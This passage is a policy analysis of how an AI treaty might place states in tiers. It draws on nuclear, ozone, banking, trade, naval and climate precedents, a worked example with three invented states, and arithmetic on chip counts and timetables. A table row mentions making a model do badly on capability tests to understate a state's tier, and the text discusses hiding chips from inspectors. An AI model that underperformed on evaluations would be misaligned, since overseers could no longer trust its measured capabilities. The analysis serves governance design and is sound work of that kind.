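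The statute doesn't name the most advanced members or give a formula for measuring how advanced a member is. The board decides, and its choices have been very stable. India has long held one of these seats although it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the seats depend on technical ability, not good standing under another agreement. The most advanced members get reliable seats but no veto, and the other members can outvote them.

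The Test-Ban Treaty, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), has a more detailed version for the 51-member council it would set up. Each of six regions would fill at least a third of its seats according to nuclear capabilities relevant to the treaty. The region could also consider how many monitoring stations a state hosts, its expertise in monitoring and its contribution to the budget. One seat per region would rotate in alphabetical order, so every state would eventually get a turn. A separate list assigns each state to its region. The parties could add a state to it by a two-thirds vote, but moving a state to another region would require consensus, presumably because the move would change the competition for seats in both regions.

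*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, names the United States and China as the only initial members of its executive council. They would appoint the head of the technical body, approve surprise inspections and set the budget. Every council decision would need both to agree, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. They could invite other parties to take part in debates but would not have to.

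With so few members and a veto for each, the council looks more like the permanent membership of the UN Security Council than the nuclear agency's board, which the institute's drafters describe as its model. The UN Charter also assigns permanent seats by name, and that precedent is not encouraging. The Charter still lists the "Republic of China" and the "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics", although Beijing took over the first seat in 1971 and Russia the second in 1991. No permanent member has been added since 1945.

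The drafters argue for such a small council because no agreement is viable without both countries and a body of two can respond faster than a larger one. They also expect to admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI, and they deliberately leave the choice of states to negotiation, since the offer of a seat may persuade a reluctant government to join. But the draft contains no test for admission, and because council decisions need consensus, either founder could probably keep a third state out indefinitely. A state such as the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes machines essential to advanced chip factories, would have to give up its leverage before it knew whether it would get a seat.

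In return, the council's members would pay the whole regular budget. This rule, which the nuclear agency lacks, is sensible because a state that wants a vote on other states' training runs would have to share the cost.

### The American chip-export groups of 2025

The most ambitious attempt so far to sort the world's states for AI purposes was a domestic US regulation. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, to control exports of advanced AI chips. It put every country into one of three groups. Eighteen allies, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. All other countries could buy chips up to a limit.

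The default limit was 790 million units of "total processing performance" per country for the years 2025 to 2027. An H100 counts as about 15,840 units, so each country could import roughly

790,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 50,000 H100s.

Governments that reached a security agreement with Washington could double this limit, and companies that met certain security conditions could apply for separate allowances. Small orders did not count toward the limit. By the method used earlier, 50,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days, so the limit would have slowed countries in the middle group but still let them reach what was then the frontier.

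India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same default as Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000. The grouping also divided the European Union, even though goods move freely between its members. Ten member states were among the allies, and the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, were in the middle group. Switzerland, Israel and Singapore were also in the middle group. The European Commission objected at once, and Polish ministers asked why a NATO ally should face a limit. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, attacked the rule as government overreach.

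The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The administration also had commercial reasons for dropping the rule, and other governments had no part in writing it, so its failure doesn't prove that they would reject any three-way grouping. In a treaty negotiation, Poland could have refused to sign until it was moved up a tier. The final list would have been more acceptable, but less closely related to the smuggling risk that worried American officials.

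### What an AI annex could safely name

Few governments would dispute that the United States and China belong on a list of frontier states, but they would disagree about which others do. If being listed meant more inspections, France would probably point out how small its leading developer, Mistral AI, is beside the American ones, yet it might cite the same company as proof that it is an AI power if being listed meant a council seat. Drafters can reduce the incentive to argue this way by using a single list for inspections, payments and votes, so that a government has to accept all three or none.

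Listing Taiwan as a state would provoke Beijing. The American export rule could name it as a favoured destination because China had no say in the text. For a treaty, the institute's drafters suggest following nuclear practice. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but has said it considers itself bound by that treaty's principles, and it accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the nuclear agency. A similar arrangement could cover Taiwan's chip factories without anyone having to decide what to call Taiwan.

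Since developers can move to an unlisted country, the ban on dangerous training and the duty to supervise frontier runs should apply to every party, not only to listed states. Naming states is safer for matters where a mistake affects only money or influence, such as initial council seats and budget contributions. If the list is out of date by 2029, the wrong government may be paying for inspections, but inspectors will still be able to enter the data centre.

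## Placing states in tiers by measurement

Drafters can use an objective criterion, a measurable test that places a state in a tier without naming it. A state's tier can then change when its figures change, so the treaty does not have to be reopened every time a list goes out of date. Negotiators then argue about what to measure, where to set the cut-off and whose figures to trust, rather than which states to name.

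### The ozone treaty's 0.3 kilograms

The Montreal Protocol gives some developing countries a ten-year delay. According to *Article 5*, the UN Environment Programme's online copy of the current text, a developing country that is party to the protocol qualifies if it uses less than 0.3 kg per person a year of the chemicals in Annex A, mainly refrigerants and fire-extinguishing gases. It has to meet this test on the day the protocol takes effect for it, or at some later point before 1 January 1999. A developing country of 50 million people could therefore use just under 15,000 tonnes a year and still qualify.

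The delay is meant to serve a country's "basic domestic needs". While using it, a party must still stay within the limit of 0.3 kg per person of the Annex A chemicals and 0.2 kg per person of a further group in Annex B. The 1987 text, also published by UNEP, already had this continuing limit. It stops a state from greatly expanding its use of the chemicals while exempt.

Consumption here means production plus imports minus exports, and each chemical counts in proportion to the damage it does to ozone. A tonne of halon 1301, used in fire extinguishers, counts as ten tonnes of the refrigerant CFC-11. Analysts similarly convert AI chips into H100-equivalents because chips differ in computing power.

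The other half of the test is much less exact, because the protocol never defines "developing country". The parties instead adopted a list of countries at their first meeting, in May 1989. UNEP's *Decision I/12E* (1989) includes Afghanistan and Bangladesh but also the Bahamas, Bahrain and Brunei, which were not poor. Later decisions in UNEP's index deal with requests from Cyprus, Romania and Croatia to come off the list.

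The consumption limit excludes developing countries that already use a lot of the chemicals, and the requirement of developing-country status excludes rich countries that use little. An AI treaty would need both tests if its lower tier gave states extra time or money. Otherwise, Switzerland might qualify for help because it has few chips, or a poor state might qualify for a delay despite having an enormous data centre.

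### How regulators rank the largest banks

Bank regulators have a more elaborate test, and they run it every year. Since 2011 the Financial Stability Board, a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, has published a list of the banks whose failure could damage the world economy. The method comes from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* gives equal weight to five categories, which contain 13 indicators between them:

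- size
- activity across borders
- connections with other financial institutions
- substitutability, meaning how hard it would be for other banks to take over its services, such as payments
- complexity, for example its holdings of derivatives and assets that are hard to value

For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample of large banks and multiply by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the total gets 300 points. They combine the indicators into a score for each category and then average the five categories. If a bank's shares in the five categories were 3%, 2%, 2%, 1% and 4%, its score would be

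(300 + 200 + 200 + 100 + 400) / 5 = 240.

Any bank above 130 points goes on the list. The list is divided into "buckets" 100 points wide, and a score of 240 falls in the second (230 to 329). Banks in the lowest bucket must hold extra capital worth 1% of their risk-weighted assets (their assets, adjusted for how risky each kind is). The requirement rises to 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3.5% in the next four buckets. No bank is in the fifth bucket. If one reached it, the Committee would add another above it, so that growing further would still raise the bank's capital requirement.

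The steps between buckets give banks a reason to stay just below a boundary. If the bank in the example cut its share of complexity from 4% to 3%, its score would fall to 220 and it would move down a bucket. With $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it would need $5 billion less capital. An AI treaty with only three tiers would probably have larger steps, which would give states a stronger reason to stay just below a boundary.

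The latest list of global systemically important banks came out on 25 November 2026. It has 29 banks, with JPMorgan Chase alone in the fourth bucket (第一财经, *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布*, 2026). The French bank BNP Paribas moved up to the third bucket, and Japan's MUFG moved down to the first. Their capital surcharges will be 2% and 1% respectively (Walker, *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*, 2026). Neither change required France or Japan to renegotiate anything.

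The system is slow to raise requirements, though. BNP Paribas (2026) said that its new ranking used data from the end of 2025 and that the higher requirement would begin in January 2028. Reductions in the requirement normally take effect at once, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). A two-year lag is tolerable for banks, but if a state's AI compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the recent worldwide rate, it would have about 11 times as much compute by the time its new duties started.

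### What supervisors may change

Supervisors can override a score by adding a bank that falls below the cut-off or moving one to a different bucket, but the Basel Committee expects such cases to be rare and wants documented, verifiable evidence. Supervisors may consider how much damage a bank's failure would do, but not how likely the failure is or how good the home country's rules are. Excluding the quality of domestic rules would also help in an AI treaty, where the United States or China might otherwise argue that its good regulation entitled it to a lower tier.

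A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower the bank's requirement than to raise it, while other countries' supervisors need a stronger case to raise it than to lower it. An AI treaty could copy this rule almost word for word, since governments would be tempted to understate their own capabilities and exaggerate their rivals'.

Even a formula with 13 indicators can give odd results. In 2013 the Committee found that substitutability was having more influence than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and the safekeeping of assets, so it capped that category at 500 points. An AI formula could easily go wrong in the same way. If Taiwan made 90% of the world's advanced AI chips, and chip-making had a fifth of the weight, that category alone would give Taiwan 1,800 points, even if it trained no models. This is almost 14 times the banks' cut-off.

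Because the scores are shares of a total, the cut-off doesn't become too low just because every bank has grown. But a state's share can stay the same while the danger grows. A state with 1% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents in Stanford's count would have 171,000. After two years of 3.3-fold annual growth, the same 1% would be about 1.9 million. Shares of the world total make sense for dividing up a budget, but a fixed amount of compute is better for deciding which data centres need inspectors, even though the parties would have to revise it.

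### States that classify themselves

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has no list of developing countries and no test for being one. Members "announce for themselves" whether they are developed or developing, as the WTO describes it. Developing members can get longer transition periods, technical help and sometimes looser limits, although other members can challenge a country's use of these benefits. One example of a looser limit, from Schöfer and Weinhardt's *The unmaking of developing countries' special rights in global trade politics*, is a cap on subsidies of 10% of the value of production for developing members, compared with 5% for developed ones.

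Self-declaration let governments avoid a hard argument when they were setting up the organisation, but the argument came back. In 2017 the US trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, complained that five of the world's six richest countries claimed to be developing. Two years later the United States proposed that a member should lose the special treatment in new negotiations if it met any one of four conditions. The version circulated by the WTO (2019) in November covered any member that

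- belonged to the OECD or had started to join it
- belonged to the G20
- had been a high-income country, by the World Bank's classification, for three years in a row
- had accounted for at least 0.5% of world trade in goods for three years in a row.

Only the last two conditions are measurements. The others depend on membership in groups of countries, as the climate convention did. The South Centre (2019), a research body set up by developing countries, objected that some of the conditions had nothing to do with trade. In a companion paper, it listed the countries each condition would cover. Any negotiator would make the same kind of list for an AI formula before agreeing to it.

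China changed its position without accepting a test. On 23 September 2025 Premier Li Qiang said that it would not seek new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. Fortune (2025) reported that this removed a dispute with Washington that had hindered reform. But Lenk explains in *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country* that China still calls itself a developing country and keeps the terms it already has. Those terms were never very generous, because China had to accept stricter conditions than most developing countries when it joined. Several negotiators told Kanth that the decision might not matter much while so few negotiations were taking place.

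Other countries did not follow. At the WTO's conference in Yaoundé in March 2026, the United States and the EU again pressed for an end to self-declaration, while India, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia defended special treatment. *Push to Dismantle Development at the WTO* (Goh, 2026), an account from an advocacy group that sides with developing countries, reports that China said it was willing to make the treatment more precise but opposed outside criteria for who should get it. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* reports that the draft declaration on reform put off any substantive recommendations until the next conference.

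Members have worked around the problem by reserving more benefits for the least developed countries, a group that the UN defines with measured thresholds. Schöfer and Weinhardt found that provisions exclusively for this group rose from 15% of decisions and agreements on special treatment in the WTO's first decade to more than 60% in the 2010s. This shift disadvantages countries that are not among the very poorest but are too small to worry other members.

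The WTO's agreement on fishing subsidies, in force since September 2025, combines self-declaration with measurement. A self-declared developing country may file some of its information just once every four years, but only if it takes no more than 0.8% of the world's marine catch. The text, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol amending the Marrakesh Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (2023), bases that share on the latest figures published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. An earlier draft went further and would have denied special treatment to any country with 10% or more of the catch, which would have excluded China, as Third World Network pointed out at the time.

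An AI treaty could reasonably let states declare their own tier when they request training or advice, because a false claim would waste only some money. Self-declaration would be a poor way to decide which states must accept inspectors, because the state with the most to hide would also have the best reason to understate its capabilities.

### What to measure for AI

Unlike the fishing figures, no indicator of a state's AI capability comes from a neutral international source. The best estimates are Epoch AI's, and companies hold most of the underlying records.

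| Indicator | Who holds the data | How a state or company could game it | How fast it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute on the state's territory | Chip makers, customs offices, data-centre operators | Smuggle chips or hide sites | About a year, if the cut-off is a fixed number of chips |
| The same compute per person | The same sources and census offices | The same methods | About a year, since population changes little |
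| Compute owned by the state's companies | The companies and their auditors | Move headquarters, or rent chips instead of buying them | About a year, or overnight after a takeover |
| Models trained above a threshold | Developers and their cloud suppliers | Stop just below it, or copy a larger model's abilities | A year or two, as developers need less compute |
| Chip-making capacity | Chip makers and the few firms that equip them | Conceal a production line, which is difficult | Slowly, since factories take years to build |
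| Capability of domestic models | Developers, and testers who have access | Hold back the best model, or make it do badly on tests | Within months |

Compute on a state's territory is the most useful of these for assessing danger, and inspectors can check it on site. A state's measured share depends heavily on the unit. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites a count in which the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. Its share of AI compute is far higher, because many data centres contain few or no AI chips. Even with a good unit, the amount can be disputed. Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips in China has such a wide range that a difference of that size would move most countries up or down a tier.

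Dividing by population, as Montreal does, would be a mistake for the heavier duties. It made sense for refrigerators because the number a country wants depends on its population, but a dangerous model trained in a populous country is just as dangerous as the same model trained in a small one. Even on the higher estimate of the world's compute, China has only about 3 H100-equivalents per thousand people. A state of half a million people with 5,000 H100-equivalents would have 10 per thousand and rank well above China.

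Counting by owner identifies the government that can give a company orders, but very few companies hold the records. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) cites an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft control more than two-thirds of the world's cloud market. A small host state could ask them who uses the chips in its data centres, but it might have little leverage if they refused. This method also misses developers that rent chips. Banking rules offer a partial answer. Supervisors score the whole banking group, including foreign subsidiaries, but a host country can still impose requirements on the part that operates there.

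Counting each state's large models comes closest to measuring frontier development, but it moves a state up a tier only after the training has happened. It also requires a rule for deciding which state a model belongs to. This is even harder to decide when tiers depend on model capability, because a company could download the weights of a strong Chinese model, train it a little further and present the result as a national achievement. Its government might even encourage this for the prestige if it didn't know that the model would put the country in a higher tier.

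Chip-making capacity is hard to fake, but it is a poor measure of what a state does with AI. A treaty should use it to decide which states must report on chip production and sales.

### Three invented states

Suppose a treaty has a lower, a middle and a top tier, and three very different states want to join.

Hostland has 40 million people and 1.2 million H100-equivalents, nearly all of them in data centres that foreign companies own. Those companies have trained three models there, each with more than 10^26 FLOP. Hostland's own best model is one that a local company downloaded and retrained.

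Firmland has 60 million people and only 60,000 H100-equivalents at home. But one of its companies, a frontier developer, has trained two models above 10^26 FLOP in other countries. Firmland's companies own 900,000 H100-equivalents in total, mostly abroad.

Richland is a wealthy state of 500,000 people. It has 30,000 locally owned H100-equivalents and a factory that makes 5% of the world's advanced AI chips, but it has trained no large models.

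The cut-offs in the table are invented too.

| Indicator | Middle tier from | Top tier from | Hostland | Firmland | Richland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute on territory (H100-equivalents) | 50,000 | 500,000 | 1,200,000: top | 60,000: middle | 30,000: lower |
| Compute on territory per thousand people | 5 | 50 | 30: middle | 1: lower | 60: top |
| Compute its companies own | 50,000 | 500,000 | 20,000: lower | 900,000: top | 30,000: lower |
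| Models above 10^26 FLOP trained on its territory | 1 | 2 | 3: top | 0: lower | 0: lower |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP trained by its companies | 1 | 2 | 0: lower | 2: top | 0: lower |
| Share of world production of advanced AI chips | 1% | 10% | 0%: lower | 0%: lower | 5%: middle |
| Best domestic model's score, relative to the world's best | 70% | 90% | 80%: middle | 95%: top | 40%: lower |

All three states appear in every tier. Each government could therefore find an indicator that suited it and defend it with a straight face.

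Averaging the indicators, as the bank regulators do, makes the result steadier but can place states too low. With 2 points for the top tier, 1 for the middle and 0 for the lower, Hostland averages 0.86, Firmland 1.0 and Richland 0.43. Rounding to the nearest tier would put Hostland and Firmland in the middle, even though Hostland has the machines for frontier training and Firmland has the company that does it. Using each state's highest result can place states too high, since it would put all three in the top tier, including Richland with its 30,000 chips.

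Matching each indicator to a duty would be better. Hostland's compute would give it a host state's duties, such as stopping unauthorised runs. Firmland would take on a home state's duties, such as licensing its developer, because of its ownership and training record. Richland would report what its chip factory sells. But a government could then seek influence under one indicator while avoiding inspection under another, which a single list for all purposes would prevent.

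The example also shows how easily some results could change. If Firmland's frontier developer, which owns nearly all of its foreign chips, moved its headquarters to Richland, the two states would trade tiers on ownership and on training by domestic companies, even though no chips had moved. Hostland's position would not change, which is a good reason not to rely on ownership alone.

Richland's 30,000 chips put it in the lower tier on total compute, but by the method used earlier, those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 97 days. If the parties fear a run of that size, a cut-off of 50,000 chips is too high. They should set the cut-off by working back from the training run to the number of chips it requires, instead of choosing a round number that keeps a friendly government out of a higher tier.

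### Lists, criteria and mixtures of the two

Negotiators who use a criterion still argue about individual states, as the South Centre's papers show, but they have to give reasons. In 2025 Poland could reasonably have asked what figure separated it from Germany in the American chip rules, and no such figure was public. Under a criterion, each government can check its own result and challenge the data.

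The greater advantage of placing states by measurement is that a state agrees, when it ratifies the treaty, to change tiers if it later crosses a threshold. A state on a list of exempt countries can usually refuse to move. The delegates who rejected an automatic attachment to the Kyoto Protocol understood this difference. Some parliaments will object to accepting duties that depend on future figures, so the treaty should fix the duties of every tier at the start and let only a state's tier change.

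Lists still have the advantage where the data are bad, as they are for smuggled chips, and for naming the first council members.

Most working systems combine measurement with another method. The Montreal Protocol adds a list, and the fishing agreement adds self-declaration. In banking, supervisors first calculate scores, then national authorities propose adjustments, and the Financial Stability Board publishes the final decision as a list of names. Each listed bank knows which bucket it is in, and regulators can still correct a foolish result.

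For an AI treaty, the technical body could calculate each state's tier every year and publish a provisional list for the parties to vote on. The voting rule would probably matter more than the formula. If a majority had to approve every move to a higher tier, the many states in the lower tiers could protect one another, as the states outside Annex I did in the climate talks. The calculated result should therefore stand unless, say, two-thirds of the parties vote to change it. A government that wants its own duties reduced should have to meet the banks' tougher standard of proof.

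This mixture is the best choice for inspection and licensing, where an outdated list could leave a dangerous site unsupervised. A state's duties as a host should depend on the compute on its territory, and its duties as a home state should depend on the training its companies do. If a government will not let anyone count its chips, the technical body should use the highest credible estimate until it allows a count.

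## Setting amounts and timetables for each tier

Placing a state in the top tier establishes that it owes more than others, but not how much more or by what date. The Washington Naval Treaty set amounts as a ratio between rival fleets. The Kyoto Protocol gave each listed state its own percentage target, and the Montreal Protocol gave some states more time to comply.

### The battleship ratios of 1922

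By 1921 the United States, Japan and Britain were racing to build warships, which was straining all three budgets. In February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy that capped each navy's aircraft carriers and its capital ships (roughly, battleships). The limits come from the official text, *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

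| Party | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the US figure | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

With a few exceptions, no party could start building a new capital ship for ten years. Each ship was limited to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, regardless of which party built it.

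The Japanese navy had calculated that it needed 70% of its opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific. American planners had reached about the same figure, so they insisted on 60%. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half of the largest battleships the treaty allowed.

Japan's chief delegate, Kato Tomosaburo, was an admiral and the serving navy minister, and he overruled the protesting officers in his delegation. Nakatani explains in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online that Kato wanted good relations with the United States and relief for Japan's finances. In return, he also got Article XIX, which stopped the United States, Britain and Japan from building new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, so an American fleet would have had to fight far from a well-defended base. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years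 Later*, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, accepted the trade because he doubted Congress would support such fortifications anyway.

Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the 60% ratio. The treaty had not limited the total tonnage of cruisers and smaller ships, and the argument over 60% or 70% resumed when governments met in London in 1930 to set those limits. Japan settled for 60% of the American figure in heavy cruisers and about 70% across all auxiliary ships. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* describes how the chief of the naval general staff then tried to get the Emperor to block the London treaty.

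In November 1934 Japan's ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, called the ratios inappropriate and proposed "a common upper limit for all navies", according to *No Ratios*, a press report in Papers Past. A month later he gave notice that Japan would end the 1922 treaty, describing its basic policy as "the discontinuance of the ratio system" (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). Hull (1934) replied for the United States that nations should have equal security, which did not mean equal armaments because their defensive needs differed (*Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*). Under the treaty's terms, one party's notice ended it for all five, and it expired at the end of 1936.

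The ratio was only one of the causes. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and was leaving the League of Nations, so it might have abandoned a treaty with equal limits too. But the ratio gave the treaty's opponents in Tokyo a simple grievance, which the government chose to cite.

### Two rivals with 100 and 15 units

Suppose a leader has 100 units of installed compute and a follower has 15. This ratio is close to the ratio between the American and Chinese shares of AI compute added since 2022. The table shows how several rules that sound fair would change the two totals.

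| Rule | Leader | Follower | Gap | Follower as a share of leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 15 | 85 | 15% |
| Both grow by 10% | 110 | 16.5 | 93.5 | 15% |
| Both add 10 units | 110 | 25 | 85 | 23% |
| Both cut by half | 50 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 15% |
| Both stay at or below 50 | 50 | up to 50 | as little as 0 | up to 100% |

If the leader has 100 units of chips and the follower has 15, equal growth of 10% a year widens the gap from 85 units to 93.5 after one year and about 137 after five. The follower's stock stays at 15% of the leader's, so the follower can never move up in relative terms while the rule lasts. An equal cap allows the gap to close. At 50 units, the leader has to switch off half its chips, while the follower may more than triple its stock. Even a cap of 100, which takes nothing from the leader today, lets the follower draw level.

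A leader would therefore prefer a ratio and a follower an equal cap, as Hull and Saito did. But each will also compare the treaty with what it expects to happen without one. In 1922 Britain accepted equality with the United States although its fleet was larger, because an unlimited race could have left it in third place. China may make a similar comparison over chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. A guaranteed 15% is a decent offer if Beijing believes this estimate, but if it expects to solve its chip problem by 2030, the same 15% would hold it back just as it was about to catch up.

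China is much closer to the United States in capability than in compute. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead. Epoch AI, the source of that figure, found that the lag since 2023 had averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Rankings within that gap change quickly. The Chinese model Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology* (2026). Model rankings could therefore still change under a frozen ratio of chips, because a follower with better training methods could gain ground.

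Finke warns that what governments want from an agreement may depend sensitively on the size of the lead. The agreement Finke considers sets a single upper limit on training compute, which is an equal cap, though the paper doesn't compare equal caps with ratios. With a US lead of only seven months, Chinese developers could reach the same limit within the first year or so. Washington would sign only if it feared dangerous AI more than it feared a tie. Finke assumes it would be that worried, because governments willing to negotiate such limits would probably rate the risk as highly as they rated nuclear war in the 1960s. The Trump administration's refusal to require licences suggests that it does not hold that view now. A leading country less worried than Finke assumes would probably insist on a ratio, or not sign.

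The naval negotiators combined the two approaches, setting equal limits on individual ships and unequal limits on fleets. An AI treaty could likewise set one ceiling for any single training run and different caps on installed compute. Most of the reduction in catastrophic risk would come from the common ceiling. If one unit in the example is 100,000 H100s, the follower's 15 units are about 50 times what a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs over 100 days, so a cap on the follower's total might reassure the leader but would not prevent a dangerous run.

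The ratio should also expire or become more equal on a set schedule. If the leader's cap stayed at 100 and the follower's grew by 25% a year, the two would be equal after about eight and a half years. The United States would probably refuse full equality, but even a schedule that stopped at 40 or 50 would give Chinese supporters of the treaty something to defend at home. Kato's bargain suggests an alternative in which the follower accepts a lower cap and the leader gives up a different advantage, such as some military use of its compute.

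### Kyoto's percentages and the choice of a base year

Kyoto's negotiators gave each state in Annex B a limit on its average yearly emissions in 2008–2012, usually as a percentage of its emissions in 1990. The United States agreed to cut by 7%, slightly less than the EU and slightly more than Japan. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level. Norway could rise by 1%, Australia by 8% and Iceland by 10%. No formula produced these numbers. The EU then divided its 8% cut among its 15 members, requiring Luxembourg to cut by 28% and allowing Portugal to increase by 27%.

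Individual percentages let negotiators account for each country's circumstances, and nearly every country that stayed in the protocol complied. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment*, examined the final figures for the 36 countries that took part fully. Nine emitted more than their targets allowed, including Japan, Spain and even Iceland, whose target allowed a 10% increase. All nine made up the difference through the protocol's trading mechanisms, for instance by buying other countries' unused allowances.

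The group beat its target by 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. But Shishlov and colleagues estimated that 2.2 billion tonnes of this was "hot air", allowances that former communist countries did not need because their industries had collapsed after 1990. The rules for counting forests and land use accounted for another 0.4 billion tonnes. The group would still have met its target if only one of these had been removed, but together they exceed the whole surplus. Full compliance with a treaty can therefore be poor evidence of how much its parties changed.

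The base year would matter even more for AI, because the quantity grows so fast. If a state's installed compute rises 3.3-fold during 2026, a 40% cut from its level at the end of the year would leave it with

0.6 × 3.3 ≈ 2

times as much as it had at the start. Negotiators could spend months arguing over whether the cut should be 30% or 40% and lose far more by letting the base year slip. A future base year would set off a rush to buy chips, just as a future cut-off date would, so the treaty should use a date that has already passed when talks begin, even though the figures for it will be imperfect.

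The Kyoto Protocol's emissions trading is a poor precedent for the ceiling on training runs, because one state's restraint can't offset another's dangerous model. Trading would make more sense for installed compute, but only if the buyer accepted inspection of the extra chips.

### Later dates in Montreal and Kigali

Under the Montreal Protocol, a developing country with low enough consumption had the same duties as other countries but could delay each control by ten years. Rich countries later moved their deadline forward and ended nearly all production of CFCs, the main refrigerants covered, by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. The delay helped developing countries because companies elsewhere had by then developed substitutes and brought them to market.

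Many of those substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce them too. UNEP OzonAction's *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* sets out four timetables, two for developed countries and two for developing ones.

| Group | Base years | First limit | Later cuts | Final cut |
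|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 10% cut in 2019 | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 2011–2013 | 5% cut in 2020 | 35% in 2025, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2020–2022 | Freeze in 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 80% in 2045 |
| India, Iran, Iraq, Pakistan and six Gulf states | 2024–2026 | Freeze in 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 | 85% in 2047 |

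Each country's baseline is its average HFC production or consumption in the base years, plus part of its earlier allowance for HCFCs, an older family of refrigerants. Developing countries add 65% of that allowance and most developed countries add 15%, which gives developing countries extra room to grow.

Bargaining power probably explains why some countries got the slowest timetable. The official reason is heat, since some alternatives work less well in very hot places. But the amendment has a separate exemption for hot countries, and 25 of the 34 countries on that list, including Chad and Niger, follow the ordinary timetable for developing countries. India is on the slowest timetable but not on the exemption list. According to IGSD (2016), a Washington environmental institute, India, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states had opposed the amendment for years. Argentina and Brazil had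 also opposed it, but they did not get the later dates.

A draft of UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that all but one of the developed countries met their first two targets, and that almost all developing countries with a 2024 freeze met it. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. But the generous baselines made the freeze easier to meet, and the slowest group has no limit until 2028. The parties can also adjust the pace. *Kigali Amendment*, a page from the fluorocarbon industry, lists technology reviews every five years and a possible two-year postponement of the 2028 freeze.

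The Kigali Amendment set separate deadlines for licensing and for cuts. Every party had to license HFC imports and exports by 2019, or soon after joining, though developing countries that could not manage this had until 2021. Officials needed the licences to know how much HFC their countries were using, so it made sense to require them years before the first reduction. For the same reason, an AI treaty should require licensing laws well before any cut in installed compute.

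### When the delay outlasts the rule

HFC use was growing by 10–15% a year in 2016. At 15%, it would quadruple in about ten years. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, it quadruples in 18 months. During a four-year delay, the gap between Kigali's two freeze dates, it would grow almost 40-fold.

A ten-year delay would make a compute threshold nearly meaningless. If compute requirements keep falling threefold a year, what takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP in ten years, or seven weeks on a single H100. The rule would be obsolete even at half that pace. Ten years is also twice the five-year term of the agreement Finke proposes, which could be extended by two years.

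Security standards go out of date faster. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Suppose a state gets two years to bring its data centres up to standard, and a company stores a new frontier model in one of them on the first day. Unless the treaty has stopped developers from publishing such weights, anyone will probably be able to download an equally capable model about 20 months before the standard applies. Thieves could also steal several newer models from the same data centre during the two years.

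But governments need time. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and its rules for general-purpose models first applied in August 2025. A ministry with three AI specialists can't write a licensing law in four months. The treaty can give its country two years, provided no training run above the threshold takes place there until the law is in force. Similarly, a state could have as long as it liked to meet the security standard if companies kept dangerous weights out of its data centres until it did. Under these conditions, a country that legislated slowly would delay only its own AI industry. The Montreal Protocol set a precedent by requiring developing countries to stay within a consumption limit during their ten-year grace period.

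## Moving states up as their capabilities grow

A grace period gives a state time to meet duties it already has. A treaty also needs a rule for a state that joins with a few hundred AI chips and five years later has a few hundred thousand. Graduation moves such a state into a tier with heavier duties.

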